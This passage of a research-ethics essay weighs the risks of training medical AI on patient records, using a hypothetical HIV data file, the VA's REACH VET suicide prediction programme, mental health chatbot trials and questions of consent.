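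Another fix is to require more benefit per unit of harm as the risk to participants rises. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe a proposal by Williams and co-authors that requires a benefit-to-harm ratio of 1:1 in low-risk studies, 100:1 in medium-risk ones and at least 1,000:1 in high-risk ones. Above a 1% risk, the required ratio grows with the square of the risk, so a study with a 10% risk of death would need a ratio of 100,000:1. The ratio in the HIV file is 200:1, which is enough if the committee classes a 1 in 1,000 risk of death as medium, but not if it classes that risk as high.

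### How the Declaration of Helsinki can put participants first

Paragraph 7 of the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki never allows the purposes of research to take precedence over participants' rights and interests. Yet paragraph 16 allows research whose importance outweighs the risks and burdens to participants, which seems to be the trade-off that paragraph 7 forbids.

Paragraph 7 must allow people to run some risks for someone else's sake. Otherwise it would rule out taking a blood sample purely for research, and it would conflict with paragraph 17, under which researchers compare the predictable risks with the benefits to participants and to other people with the condition. *The ethics of human volunteer studies involving experimental exposure to pesticides* made a similar point about an earlier version of the Declaration, saying that people must interpret its articles in the light of one another.

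The wording of paragraph 16 suggests how to reconcile the two. Research "may only" go ahead if its importance outweighs the risks, so every study must meet this condition, but meeting it is not enough. Paragraph 7 limits what researchers may do to participants, however important the aim. A risk taken for others can respect a participant's rights and interests if the participant freely accepts it, or if it is so small that nobody could reasonably object, like the risk of driving a friend to the station.

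The HIV file easily meets paragraph 16. It fails paragraph 7 because the risk isn't small and the 100 men haven't accepted it. Paragraph 18 requires researchers to be confident that they have adequately assessed the risks and can manage them satisfactorily. The file probably fails this too, because the team can't manage the risk once an armed group has the addresses.

The hospital might answer that gay men as a group will benefit from better HIV care. Weisser-Lohmann doubts this kind of argument because it presupposes that participants identify with the group and its interests, and any of them may not. She also reports a milder view, that people are useful to one another all the time without any insult to their dignity. That view seems to fit a study that uses someone's blood result, but it is much harder to apply to one that risks his life.

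### Is there a limit to what people may volunteer for?

If the 100 men had agreed, the objection under paragraph 7 would be much weaker. Ethicists disagree about whether some risks are too high even with consent. *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), a philosopher's blog post, argues that there is no absolute upper limit and that, given informed consent, the risk need only be proportionate to the value of the knowledge, because beneficence and respect for people's choices then both support allowing the research. Steel uses the philosopher Richard Chappell's phrase "anti-beneficent paternalism" for stopping such volunteers, which overrides their choice and leaves other people worse off.

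The Common Rule sets no maximum risk for consenting adults. According to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, the CIOMS guidelines hold that some risks are unjustifiable even with consent and great social value, and 2021 guidance from the World Health Organization rules out studies that pose "serious or irreversible harm". Neither specifies how likely the harm has to be. Rid (2012), in *Risk and Risk-Benefit Evaluations in Biomedical Research*, notes that debates about minimal risk have made some progress toward setting upper limits, but only for people who can't consent, and they take part in a small portion of studies.

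David Resnik proposed that healthy volunteers should not face more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability, though he would allow slightly more for a compelling public health problem. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find it unclear how he derived this limit, but observe that 1% roughly matches an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, 1 in 95. The risk of a single ride is thousands of times smaller, so a comparison with driving can support almost any limit, depending on the period of driving someone picks.

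According to Miller and Joffe, Alex London's principle is that the uncompensated risks of research must not exceed those of similar activities that exist to help others and are under public oversight. London's examples include firefighting and emergency medical services. Miller and Joffe think donating an organ to a stranger is closer to research, because the donor, like a research participant, submits to a procedure and relies on a professional's skill. The table combines estimates from Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues and the tuberculosis paper.

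| Activity | Deaths per million |
|---|---|
| Fires (firefighters killed, per million fires) | 34 |
| Donating a kidney | 310 |
| One year in the military | 376 |
| *Being one of the 100 men in the HIV file* | *1,000* |
| Donating the right lobe of the liver | 4,000 |

If the men had consented, their risk would have been about three times a kidney donor's and a quarter of a liver donor's, and well within Resnik's limit.

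Miller and Joffe nevertheless reject any fixed ceiling. A comparison shows which risks a society permits, which may not be the ones it ought to permit, and they see no way to choose a number that isn't arbitrary. Their main historical example is Walter Reed's work on yellow fever in Cuba around 1900. Reed's team exposed volunteers to infected mosquitoes and patients' blood when the disease killed 10% to 60% of those who caught it. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and one researcher who had experimented on himself died. Miller and Joffe think comparable risks might be acceptable today in a public health emergency.

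They are far more cautious about ordinary research, and their reason applies strongly to algorithms. They imagine healthy people giving up a kidney so that a laboratory can study it and then throw it away. The surgical risk is the same as in ordinary donation, but hardly any committee would approve. An ordinary donor can be fairly sure of saving somebody, whereas nobody can reliably estimate the chance that one study will improve anyone's health. A real research team would likewise have to guess the 10% figure in the HIV case.

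*Towards identifying an upper limit of risk* defends a limit set by comparison with other risky activities, but concedes that the activities usually chosen bring more certain benefits and considerable social esteem. A liver donor's friends may admire him for donating, but the men in the HIV file can't be admired in this way because they can't tell anyone what they did.

Segal and Wendler try to explain why consent should have a limit. Consent lets people make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong them, as when someone invites a visitor into her home. They argue that this power extends only as far as it serves people's interests, or as far as respect for them requires. Because people make mistakes, they are better off without the power to let others play Russian roulette on them. Segal and Wendler think it would clearly be wrong to expose ten willing adults to a 50% risk of death for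 a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving treatment for a common illness, even though the expected benefits could outweigh the harms if there were enough future patients. They would allow kidney biopsies for research, since the estimated risk of death, between 1 in 8,000 and 3 in 1,000, overlaps with that of donating a kidney.

This argument is better at showing that there should be some limit on risk than at showing where the limit should be. It is also weaker against a volunteer who has made no mistake and wants to run a large risk for others. But the 50% study is an extreme case, and real disputes concern much smaller risks. According to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, some critics early in the pandemic thought COVID-19 challenge trials were too dangerous at an estimated 0.03% risk of death, which is less than a third of the risk each of the 100 men would face.

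### Comparing people one at a time

Contractualists, most famously T. M. Scanlon, object to adding up benefits and harms across different people. They ask whether any one person has a stronger complaint against going ahead than any other person has against stopping. On this view, sparing a million people a headache can never outweigh one person's death, because each of them would suffer only a headache.

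Whether the team may build the HIV file depends on whether we compare people's complaints by their chances beforehand or by the possible outcomes. Beforehand, each of the 100 men has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of the file, and each future patient has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being saved by it. On that comparison, each man's complaint is 50 times as strong, so the team may not build the file. If we compare possible outcomes instead, a man killed by the armed group and a patient who died of untreated HIV have suffered the same loss. Some contractualists break such a tie by counting the people on each side, which favours the file. Others reply that a man who dies because of something the hospital did has a stronger complaint than a patient it failed to save.

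Unlike a total, this comparison takes account of how few people bear the danger. Awkwardly, it would also let the team go ahead if the risk of the same ten deaths were spread equally across all 50,000 patients, although just as many people would die. Each patient would then face a risk of only 1 in 500,000, so a future patient's 1 in 50,000 chance would give the stronger claim.

Weisser-Lohmann suggests a different test, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The person deciding imagines not knowing whether they, or someone in their care, will be in the study. The result depends on which roles they are allowed to imagine. If they might equally be a future patient, the file is much more likely to save them than to kill them, and they may well accept it. If they might only be one of the people whose records the team uses, they have a small chance of being murdered and little to gain.

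### When nobody has been asked

Most arguments for allowing risky trials rely on consent, as does Steel's ratio. Without consent, beneficence and respect for choice no longer support the same conclusion. London, in *For the Common Good*, defends research as a voluntary scheme of cooperation that treats its contributors as free and equal, but a patient has not volunteered if a hospital links his records without telling him.

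Segal and Wendler start from the risk that is acceptable without consent, then work out how much more risk consent can justify. Research on old records usually has to stay at that first level. For adults who can't consent and won't benefit, the CIOMS guidelines allow minimal risk, or a minor increase above it when the research has compelling social value. The men in the file could have consented, but that doesn't justify exposing them to more risk than people who couldn't. Their risk equals that of about 300 car rides, which is hard to call a minor increase.

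A team could ask the 100 men whether they would accept the risk, and shouldn't assume that everyone would refuse. *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'* reports interviews with 36 people about research into a cure for HIV. Some of those living with HIV set no upper limit on acceptable risk, while one policy-maker or bioethicist thought that very serious harm to more than 2% or 3% of patients would probably be too much. However, a list of the men would itself be dangerous, so it would be safer for clinics to ask every patient at an ordinary visit.

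### People who were never in the file

Even if all 100 men consented to the risk, they couldn't consent for others. An armed group that raids one man's home may also kill his boyfriend, who has never been a patient. The group could also run the stolen model on pharmacy records to list people whose data the team never used.

Challenge trials also endanger third parties, because a volunteer may infect someone else. For a trial with 100 volunteers, the tuberculosis paper estimates a total risk of death to third parties of 2 to 6 in a million. Researchers can keep that risk low by monitoring volunteers and isolating anyone who becomes infectious. In machine-learning research, no one can contain the risk this way after an armed group has copied a data file.

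The maximising view accounts well for bystanders because it counts every death equally. Paragraph 7 of the Declaration of Helsinki protects only participants. Paragraph 17 covers risks to the "individuals and groups involved in the research", which might include gay men as a group but probably not the boyfriend. American committees may feel unable to consider him because the rules bar them from considering long-range effects.

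Forbidding every risk to bystanders would be absurd. Ambulance drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians sometimes need ambulances, so nearly everyone gains from letting ambulances drive fast. The boyfriend gains much less from the HIV model, at best the same 1 in 50,000 chance as any other future patient. A reasonable rule would cap the risk to each bystander at the limit for people who can't consent, since bystanders had no say either.

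### When nobody knows the odds

A real team wouldn't know that the chance of a seizure is 1%. People who run challenge trials can consult the record of earlier trials. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 trials with more than 15,000 participants, which found 24 serious adverse events and no reported deaths or permanent damage. That record may understate the harms, because *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* warns of some publication bias. But research on health data has no comparable record.

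A maximiser would approve the HIV file whatever the chance of seizure, but for anyone who cares about the risk to each man, the decision depends on that unknown figure. If the true chance is 10%, each of the 100 men faces a 1 in 100 risk of death, which is Resnik's ceiling.

The precautionary principle, best known from environmental policy, holds that we should guard against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Applied simply, it would stop the team from building the file. The standard objection is that doing nothing can also kill people. Without the model, 20 more future patients are expected to die, and their deaths are just as irreversible. A rule against any choice that might lead to deaths would forbid both building the file and not building it.

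A post on a BMJ blog makes the same objection in defence of challenge trials. It argues that no society would keep search-and-rescue teams out of dangerous terrain because the risks were uncertain, and notes that surgeons began transplanting kidneys from living donors in the 1950s with no data on the long-term effects. These examples show that it is too much to require certainty about risks. But the rescuers and donors chose to take uncertain risks themselves, so the examples do little to justify choosing such risks for patients who don't know the file exists.

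Precaution is more useful as advice about the order of work. In the HIV case, postponing the whole programme by a year would lead to about two more deaths in expectation, so a long delay is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. But deleting the addresses might take only an afternoon, and the team could also test the idea first on a small file without names. If the model will fail, as it does nine times out of ten in this example, an early test might show this before anyone creates the dangerous file.

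### When someone else does the killing

If a hospital's model wrongly gives a sick patient a low score, and she dies after a doctor sends her home, the model has contributed to her death. If an armed group finds a man's address in the hospital's file and murders him there, the group has caused his death. The hospital seems less to blame for the murder, which is partly right, because it neither wanted the killing nor carried it out.

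The hospital can share the blame even if the murderers are fully responsible for the killing. A landlord who gives a violent man his ex-wife's new address can't excuse himself by saying that he only passed on an address. The hospital's share depends on whether it could have foreseen the misuse, how easily it could have prevented it, and whether its file made the killing easier. Because it accepted the records in confidence, it also has a duty to these patients that a stranger wouldn't have. A team that gave data to the US Medicaid agency while the agency still promised to use it only for health care has a good excuse for what followed, but a team that did so today would have a much weaker one.

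The distinction matters even less when a committee decides in advance. Paragraph 17 of Helsinki covers predictable risks and makes no exception for crimes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of being murdered because of the file is as bad for the man as a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from an experimental drug, and the committee should count it in full. But as under the net risks test, it should count only the danger that the file adds. If armed groups could already take the same addresses from the clinic's reception desk, the file adds less.

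One serious argument for giving less weight to harm that other people inflict is that, if researchers must stop whenever a violent group might exploit their work, such a group can shut down HIV research by threatening patients. The people it hates would then go without treatment. A hospital can reasonably refuse to give murderers that power. But the 100 men would lose their lives because of the hospital's refusal, which is a reason to let them decide.

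### What a safeguard may cost

On all of these views, it is wrong to impose risk that serves no purpose, so the team must delete the addresses if the model works just as well without them. The views conflict when reducing the risk makes the model worse. Suppose removing the addresses and the notes on sexuality cuts each man's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, but also lowers the model's chance of working from 10% to 8%. Expected deaths fall from 0.1 to 0.001, and expected lives saved fall from 20 to 16.

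| View | Original file, nobody asked | Original file, all 100 men agree | Safer file, nobody asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Best choice | Best choice | Worse, because it saves four fewer lives |
| Participant first (Helsinki) | No | Probably, if the team can manage the risk | Probably, with a committee's approval |
| Ceiling on risk | No, far above the limit without consent | Yes, under Resnik's 1% | Yes, if the risk of about three car rides is small enough |
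| Contractualist, comparing chances | No | Yes, if consent removes the men's complaint | Yes, since a future patient's chance of rescue (1 in 62,500) is now larger |

The table leaves out bystanders, and the risk to them could still rule out the original file even if the men agreed to its use. Otherwise, the disagreement is mainly about four expected lives. A maximiser thinks it wrong to give up those lives to spare 100 men a small chance of murder. On the other views, the hospital may not save them by imposing a danger on people without asking. The maximiser's case for the original file is weaker in practice than it is in the calculation, because no team could tell in advance whether a model had an 8% or a 10% chance of working, while anyone can see that a file without addresses is less useful to a killer.

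## How should suicide prediction research be weighed?

In the hypothetical HIV case, the men who might be killed because of a leak were mostly not the patients the model might save. In suicide prediction, the same person can face both the danger the model creates and the danger it is meant to prevent. If a model misses a woman who is planning to kill herself, she may die without anyone offering help. A man who isn't suicidal may die if the model flags him and armed police come to his door. And if a committee refuses to allow the research, people will go on dying by suicide at the present rate.

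### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

Suppose a health system has 1,000,000 patients, and 150 of them die by suicide each year. A model flags the 1,000 patients with the highest scores, whose risk is 30 times the average. The average risk is 150 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.015% a year, and 30 times that is 0.45%. So 4 or 5 of the 1,000 flagged patients would die by suicide that year, and more than 99% would not.

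| Invented example | People flagged | Suicides among them | Share of the 150 suicides | Flagged people who would not have died by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1%, at 30 times the average risk | 1,000 | 4.5 | 3% | 99.55% |
| Top 1%, at 10 times the average risk | 10,000 | 15 | 10% | 99.85% |
| Perfect ranking, top 0.1% | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 85% |

The model produces so many false alarms because suicide is rare, not because it ranks people badly. Even a perfect ranking would produce 850 false alarms. A lower cut-off predicts more of the deaths, but it produces 667 flags for each one instead of 222.

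The deaths the model misses matter at least as much. About 145 of the 150 deaths occur among people it did not flag, so the absence of a flag shouldn't reassure a doctor.

### When a weak prediction is still worth acting on

Suppose a nurse phones each flagged patient and arranges whatever help they want, and this prevents one in ten of the suicides among them. The calls would then save 0.45 lives a year, or one life for about every 2,200 calls. At two hours per patient, each life saved would take one employee a little over two years of work, which most health systems would consider cheap. Patients who would not have died by suicide may also be glad of the call, because people with very high scores are often in other serious trouble.

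The same prediction can't justify a dangerous response. If the health system sends police instead, and more than one visit in 2,200 causes a death, the programme causes more deaths than it prevents. Detaining people in hospital would take away the freedom of about 995 people who weren't going to die in order to hold the four or five who were.

Loss of trust could also cancel the benefit, as it could for the HIV score. The programme saves 0.45 lives among the people it flags, while 145.5 people die outside that group. If fear of the police led patients to hide suicidal thoughts, and this raised deaths outside that group by about 0.3%, the benefit would be gone. No evaluation could detect so small a rise.

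### REACH VET

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run a programme much like the invented one. Each month, its REACH VET model uses 61 variables from medical records, such as recent suicide attempts, emergency visits and prescriptions, to find the 0.1% of patients at each VA facility with the highest suicide risk. A coordinator alerts a clinician, who reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and considers changes such as closer follow-up or a safety plan for use in a crisis.

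Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that the calls have no script. Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at VA, said that a caller would tell the veteran about the elevated risk, offer resources and ask what would help. David Shulkin, who led VA when the programme began, recalled hearing of veterans who asked how the caller had known that this was the worst time of their lives. Such stories come only from people who answered the phone, but McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* reports that by September 2021 staff tried to contact 99% of flagged veterans, and that 89% of those attempts succeeded.

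*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) calculated the model's scores for five months of 2018 and checked what happened to patients in the following 30 days.

| VA patients, average month | Suicide | Suicide or suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among all 6.28 million patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Cases among the 6,276 flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
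| Share of flagged patients affected | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| Share of cases the model missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

About one in 19 flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it, which is a strong reason to phone someone. Only about one in 1,850 died by suicide within the month, so the model looks nearly useless if it is judged by deaths alone. The programme was already running in 2018, so it may have prevented some of the attempts and deaths that would have made the model look more accurate. Harris and colleagues think this effect was small.

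It is harder to find out whether the calls work. People often enter the top tier at a very bad moment, and many would recover somewhat without any call. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, therefore made three comparisons. The share of flagged veterans with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it. Among veterans just below the cut-off, whom the programme did not flag, the share fell by 4 points. The researchers then applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and found falls of 7 and 3 points. The programme's estimated effect is what remains after subtracting both background changes:

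(10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 percentage points

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, the figure VA usually quotes. The size of the effect is rather uncertain, since such a simple adjustment more than doubled it, and small differences in trend between the groups remained even with this design. But flagged veterans also had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan, so the calls probably did some good. VA classed the evaluation as part of running its health service, not as research, and no IRB reviewed it.

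Nobody has shown that REACH VET prevents deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years. A hazard ratio below 1 would favour the programme. The ratio for suicide was 1.25 at one year (0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at two years (0.68 to 1.24), and these ranges are consistent with a worthwhile benefit or with some harm. The researchers calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, more than ten times as many as the programme has flagged since it began.

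Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for the people most likely to die. Compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die by suicide are more often older men and tend to use more lethal methods. Ronald Kessler of Harvard, who helped to refine the model, told Government Executive that VA could reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money, if it applied another model to patients who had recently been in hospital. If he is right, people are dying whom staff could have saved by phoning them instead, even if the present calls harm nobody.

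### Women, race and the revised model

The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2024 that the REACH VET model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also treated being a white man as a sign of risk, and left out military sexual trauma and partner violence. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell VA they experienced military sexual trauma. Miller answered that VA had considered this history but found that it was not among the strongest predictors.

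That answer may well be true, but it doesn't show that the model is fair to women. In the 2021 evaluation, 93% of the flagged veterans were men. A variable that strongly predicts suicide among women can add very little to a model's overall accuracy if most of the deaths in its training data are men's. Male veterans do have a higher suicide rate, though, so a fair model could reasonably flag more men. The test is whether it identifies women who are going to attempt suicide as reliably as it identifies such men, which can't be determined from a list of variables.

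VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and removes race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarizes the research behind the model, which used 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans. It reports better identification of cases and equitable performance across demographic groups. These results are encouraging, but they come from predictions on records from 2016 to 2019 and don't show what happened to the people VA phoned. Removing race doesn't by itself make the model equally accurate for everyone, and VA still needs patients' race to check whether it is.

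### A model can work for one group and fail another

Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes the best-known warning, a study by Yates Coley and colleagues. They built two models from nearly 14 million mental health visits to predict suicide within 90 days. The 5% of visits that one model ranked as riskiest accounted for nearly half of the suicides among white patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. A hospital that phoned everyone in that 5% would therefore offer far less protection to the second group.

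The researchers suggest several causes. Black and Native patients have more trouble getting mental health care, so their records contain less information. Doctors are less likely to diagnose their mental illnesses, and officials may record some of their suicides as accidents. Better software can't fix these problems. But Kaiser Permanente also audited the model it actually used in Washington State, which predicts suicide attempts instead of deaths, and found no racial or ethnic disparity.

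Later studies also give mixed results. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested published models at an Indian Health Service site, with the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe. They used AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a visit followed by a suicide attempt than to one that wasn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. One model scored 0.81, another 0.68 and the clinic's existing screening 0.66. The existing screening identified none of the patients who died by suicide. Yet of the 36 people whose deaths the researchers could study, only 18 had made a recent visit at which a clinician could have intervened, so even a perfect model that runs at visits would have missed the other 18.

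The successful model came from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from the same network on more than 750,000 visits in Massachusetts. In primary care, the model identified 25% of the visits that preceded a suicide attempt, but in specialist mental health care it identified only 3%. Models retrained on local data ranked patients much better. A model's success in one place is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, and a team can't predict the result just from how similar the patients look.

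Suicide prediction models can be similarly accurate for Black and white patients. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* reports AUROCs of 0.79 for Black and 0.82 for white adolescents, a difference that chance could explain. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, which studied people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, found similar rates of misses and false alarms for Black and white patients. The second result is more useful to a committee because two groups can have the same AUROC even when a given cut-off identifies many more cases in one than in the other.

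### When people at risk talk to a chatbot

A chatbot study carries a risk that research on records doesn't, because the chatbot may give a harmful reply to a person in crisis. Dartmouth's Therabot was the first generative AI therapy chatbot tested in a clinical trial. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms among those who used it fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders.

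The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. The app had a button for emergency help, and staff monitored the conversations. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate chatbot responses. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot on a group that left out some of the people in most danger. Its results provide little evidence about how the same software would perform without supervision for anyone who downloads it.

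Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied what happens after a chatbot detects suicide risk. Users of Sona, a wellness chatbot, answered a standard question about thoughts of death or self-harm. In the second of two groups, a language model also checked each conversation for signs of suicidal thinking after it ended. An alert from either source sent the user crisis numbers and prompted a clinician to phone.

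| Sona study | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People with an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Average time before a clinician began outreach | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People a clinician reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The speed is impressive, but clinicians failed to reach most of the people they tried to help. They worked only on weekdays, although for the second group they covered the whole night. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented harm. It is also uncomfortable that an IRB exempted the parent study under a rule for benign behavioural interventions. The team recruited the second group partly for their symptoms of depression or anxiety, so that enough of them would mention suicide to test the system. A study designed to find suicidal people needs a full review, even if the chatbot is only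 meant to support well-being.

Studies that pose smaller risks need fewer safeguards. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and nobody met the criteria for a call. *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* had stronger oversight, with an independent three-member board to monitor safety. But the employer's assistance programme contacted participants who reported suicidal thoughts, and a nurse who fears for her job might prefer not to report such thoughts.

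A stopping rule for trials like these has to use signs that appear before anyone dies, such as a chatbot reply that encourages self-harm, or alerts that nobody can follow up. Even if none of 106 people died, the true risk of death could still be almost 3%, which would be appalling. For example, a team could agree to pause recruitment if it failed to reach more than half of the people with alerts. Both groups in the Sona study would have exceeded that limit.

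### Leaving a comparison group without help

The researchers knew that the 104 people on Therabot's waiting list had mental health problems. Making them wait can be fair if nobody yet knows whether the chatbot works, if they can still get ordinary care, and if the team responds to suicidal thoughts in the same way in both groups. Responding in the same way may shrink the measured difference between the groups, because a phone call can help people on the waiting list too, but helping someone in danger matters more than making the trial slightly more informative. A comparison with a waiting list also can't show whether people improved because of the chatbot or because somebody was paying attention to them, so Heinz and colleagues call for a trial that gives the comparison group something else to do.

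Prediction models create a harder version of this problem. As with the HIV score, retraining a model on the records of patients it has helped causes it to stop flagging people like them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine one solution, which is to withhold the scores from some patients' doctors and retrain the model only on those patients. These patients lose a possible benefit so that everyone else's scores stay accurate. Choosing them at random gives the best data but usually means including them without their consent. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the model gets worse.

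Chislett and colleagues argue that beneficence supports two competing aims, using the score to help the individual patient and keeping it accurate for the population. They add that where patients may come to harm without an intervention, withholding scores may be wrong even if they consent. Suicide is about as clear a case of such harm as there could be. Yet the evidence on REACH VET leaves real doubt about whether the calls prevent deaths, and VA could not resolve it without some comparison. VA could compare two kinds of help, such as a phone call and a home visit by a nurse, so that every flagged patient gets one of them. This would show which works better, but it wouldn't supply the records unaffected by an intervention that are needed for retraining.

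### Must researchers act on a flag?

Research on old records rarely creates this duty. Josselyn and colleagues checked their predictions against which patients had attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. Those 90 days had already passed, so a call couldn't have changed the outcome. The duty arises when a team scores current patients, or when a participant tells a chatbot that she wants to die.

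A direct statement like hers creates a stronger duty than a score does, because the danger is specific and a call takes little effort. A score is weaker evidence, but one in 19 of VA's flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it within a month, so it is hard to defend looking at such a list and doing nothing. Researchers who don't treat patients can pass the flag to a clinician who does. They shouldn't send the police merely because someone doesn't answer the phone. If the Sona team had done that, police could have gone to the homes of up to 99 people in its second group. The team's protocol reserved police-style welfare checks for people at acute risk whose safety clinicians couldn't confirm any other way.

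A team that only wants to test a model's accuracy can often avoid the problem by saving a copy of each day's records, waiting 90 days, and then calculating the scores the model would have given. This provides the same evidence as a silent run without creating a list of people in danger whom nobody will call. Critics could fairly call this deliberate ignorance. As in a silent run, the team's excuse weakens as evidence that the model works accumulates.

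McCarthy reports that among VA patients who had answered the standard question about thoughts of death or self-harm, 72% of suicides were by people who had said no. A study that promises to respond to every alert should therefore tell participants that they may be at risk even if there is no alert.

### ELLIPS, a guide for models that read language

Several of these systems look for signs of mental illness in what people write or say. *Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) proposes questions for researchers who build such systems. It takes autonomy, beneficence and justice from the Belmont Report, adds responsible scientific inference, credit allocation, transparency and social responsibility, and applies these seven principles to six decisions. The right-hand column applies the paper's questions to a hypothetical model that checks messages for signs of suicide risk.

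| Decision | What ELLIPS asks | For the suicide model |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Is the target useful to clinicians, and could others misuse it? | Predict who needs a call today, not a lasting label that an employer could use |
| Training data | Did people consent, and do the data represent everyone affected? | Include people who write in dialect or a second language |
| Type of model | Will it work reliably across groups, and can it explain its results? | Show the clinician which sentence caused the alert |
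| Evaluation | Where is the model unreliable? | Test it on people who are depressed but not suicidal |
| Sharing | How can researchers limit harmful uses? | Release the model only to approved researchers |
| Use in care | How can it help clinicians without replacing them? | Let a clinician decide what to do about each alert |

The question about what to predict is the most valuable, because a team can answer it before collecting any data. Rocca and colleagues criticise research on models that distinguish autistic people from people with no condition. Clinicians usually have to decide between several overlapping conditions, and the paper cites a study in which models scored up to 0.9 out of 1 on the easy comparison but no more than 0.5 on the realistic one. A suicide model trained to distinguish people in crisis from healthy volunteers would probably also perform poorly on a psychiatric ward.

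ELLIPS is less helpful with the hardest decisions in suicide prediction research. It includes the aim of maximising good and minimising harm, but no way to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each death prevented. It also doesn't cover what to do if the model flags a participant during the study. A team using it would need to add questions about who will phone that person, how soon, and what happens if nobody picks up, including at night or on a weekend. If the team has no good answers, it should score only records for which the period of predicted risk has passed.

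## Who should judge whether the risk is worth taking?

In nearly every project described so far, researchers and committees decided how much danger patients should face. Patients could instead decide for themselves by giving or refusing consent, their community could decide together, or the state could decide on behalf of the public. These judges know different things. A gay man knows better than a committee what his family would do if they saw his HIV risk score, but the committee can inspect the hospital's security and he can't.

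### Consent to inferences nobody has drawn yet

Researchers who ask for consent to train models on patients' records often can't say what others will one day be able to learn from them. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, describes a public database of more than 110,000 chest X-rays from 30,805 people. Other researchers later built a model that can match these anonymised images to X-rays in collections that aren't anonymised. Nobody could have warned the patients about this when the hospital took the X-rays, because the method didn't exist.

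Individual consent also gives people less control than it seems to. If 50,000 patients let a team use their records and one man refuses, the team can still train the model, and a clinic can still use it to score him. His refusal protects him if the research file leaks, but it doesn't stop anyone from inferring his risk from other people's records. Each patient who agrees makes it easier to infer the risks of people who didn't.

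Researchers often ask for broad consent to "future research" because they don't yet know how the data will be used. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review of 38 guidelines, warns that such wording can leave later uses to the researchers' own interpretation. Researchers could go back to patients before each new use, but some patients will have moved or died, and the hospital would have to keep addresses, which are among the most dangerous parts of the file.

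It may work better to ask patients what they don't want inferred about them and who they don't want to see the results. A man could allow his records to be used for HIV prevention research on condition that nobody estimates his sexuality or shares his score with his employer or the police. He can understand those limits without understanding the model. But they protect him only as far as the hospital keeps to them and the law allows it to, and an ethics committee can often waive consent for research on old records.

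### Do patients owe their records to others?

Some ethicists think patients have a duty to share their records. As Müller, who disagrees, reconstructs their argument, people ought to benefit others when the burden on themselves is small. Medical AI could benefit society a great deal, developers need records to build it, and sharing a record carries little risk. These ethicists conclude that everyone ought to share their records, and that researchers needn't ask permission to use some kinds of data. Porsdam Mann and co-authors, who take this view, put an American's risk of a health-data breach between 2009 and 2016 at about 0.02%. By comparison, the risk of injury in traffic in 2009 was about 0.7%.

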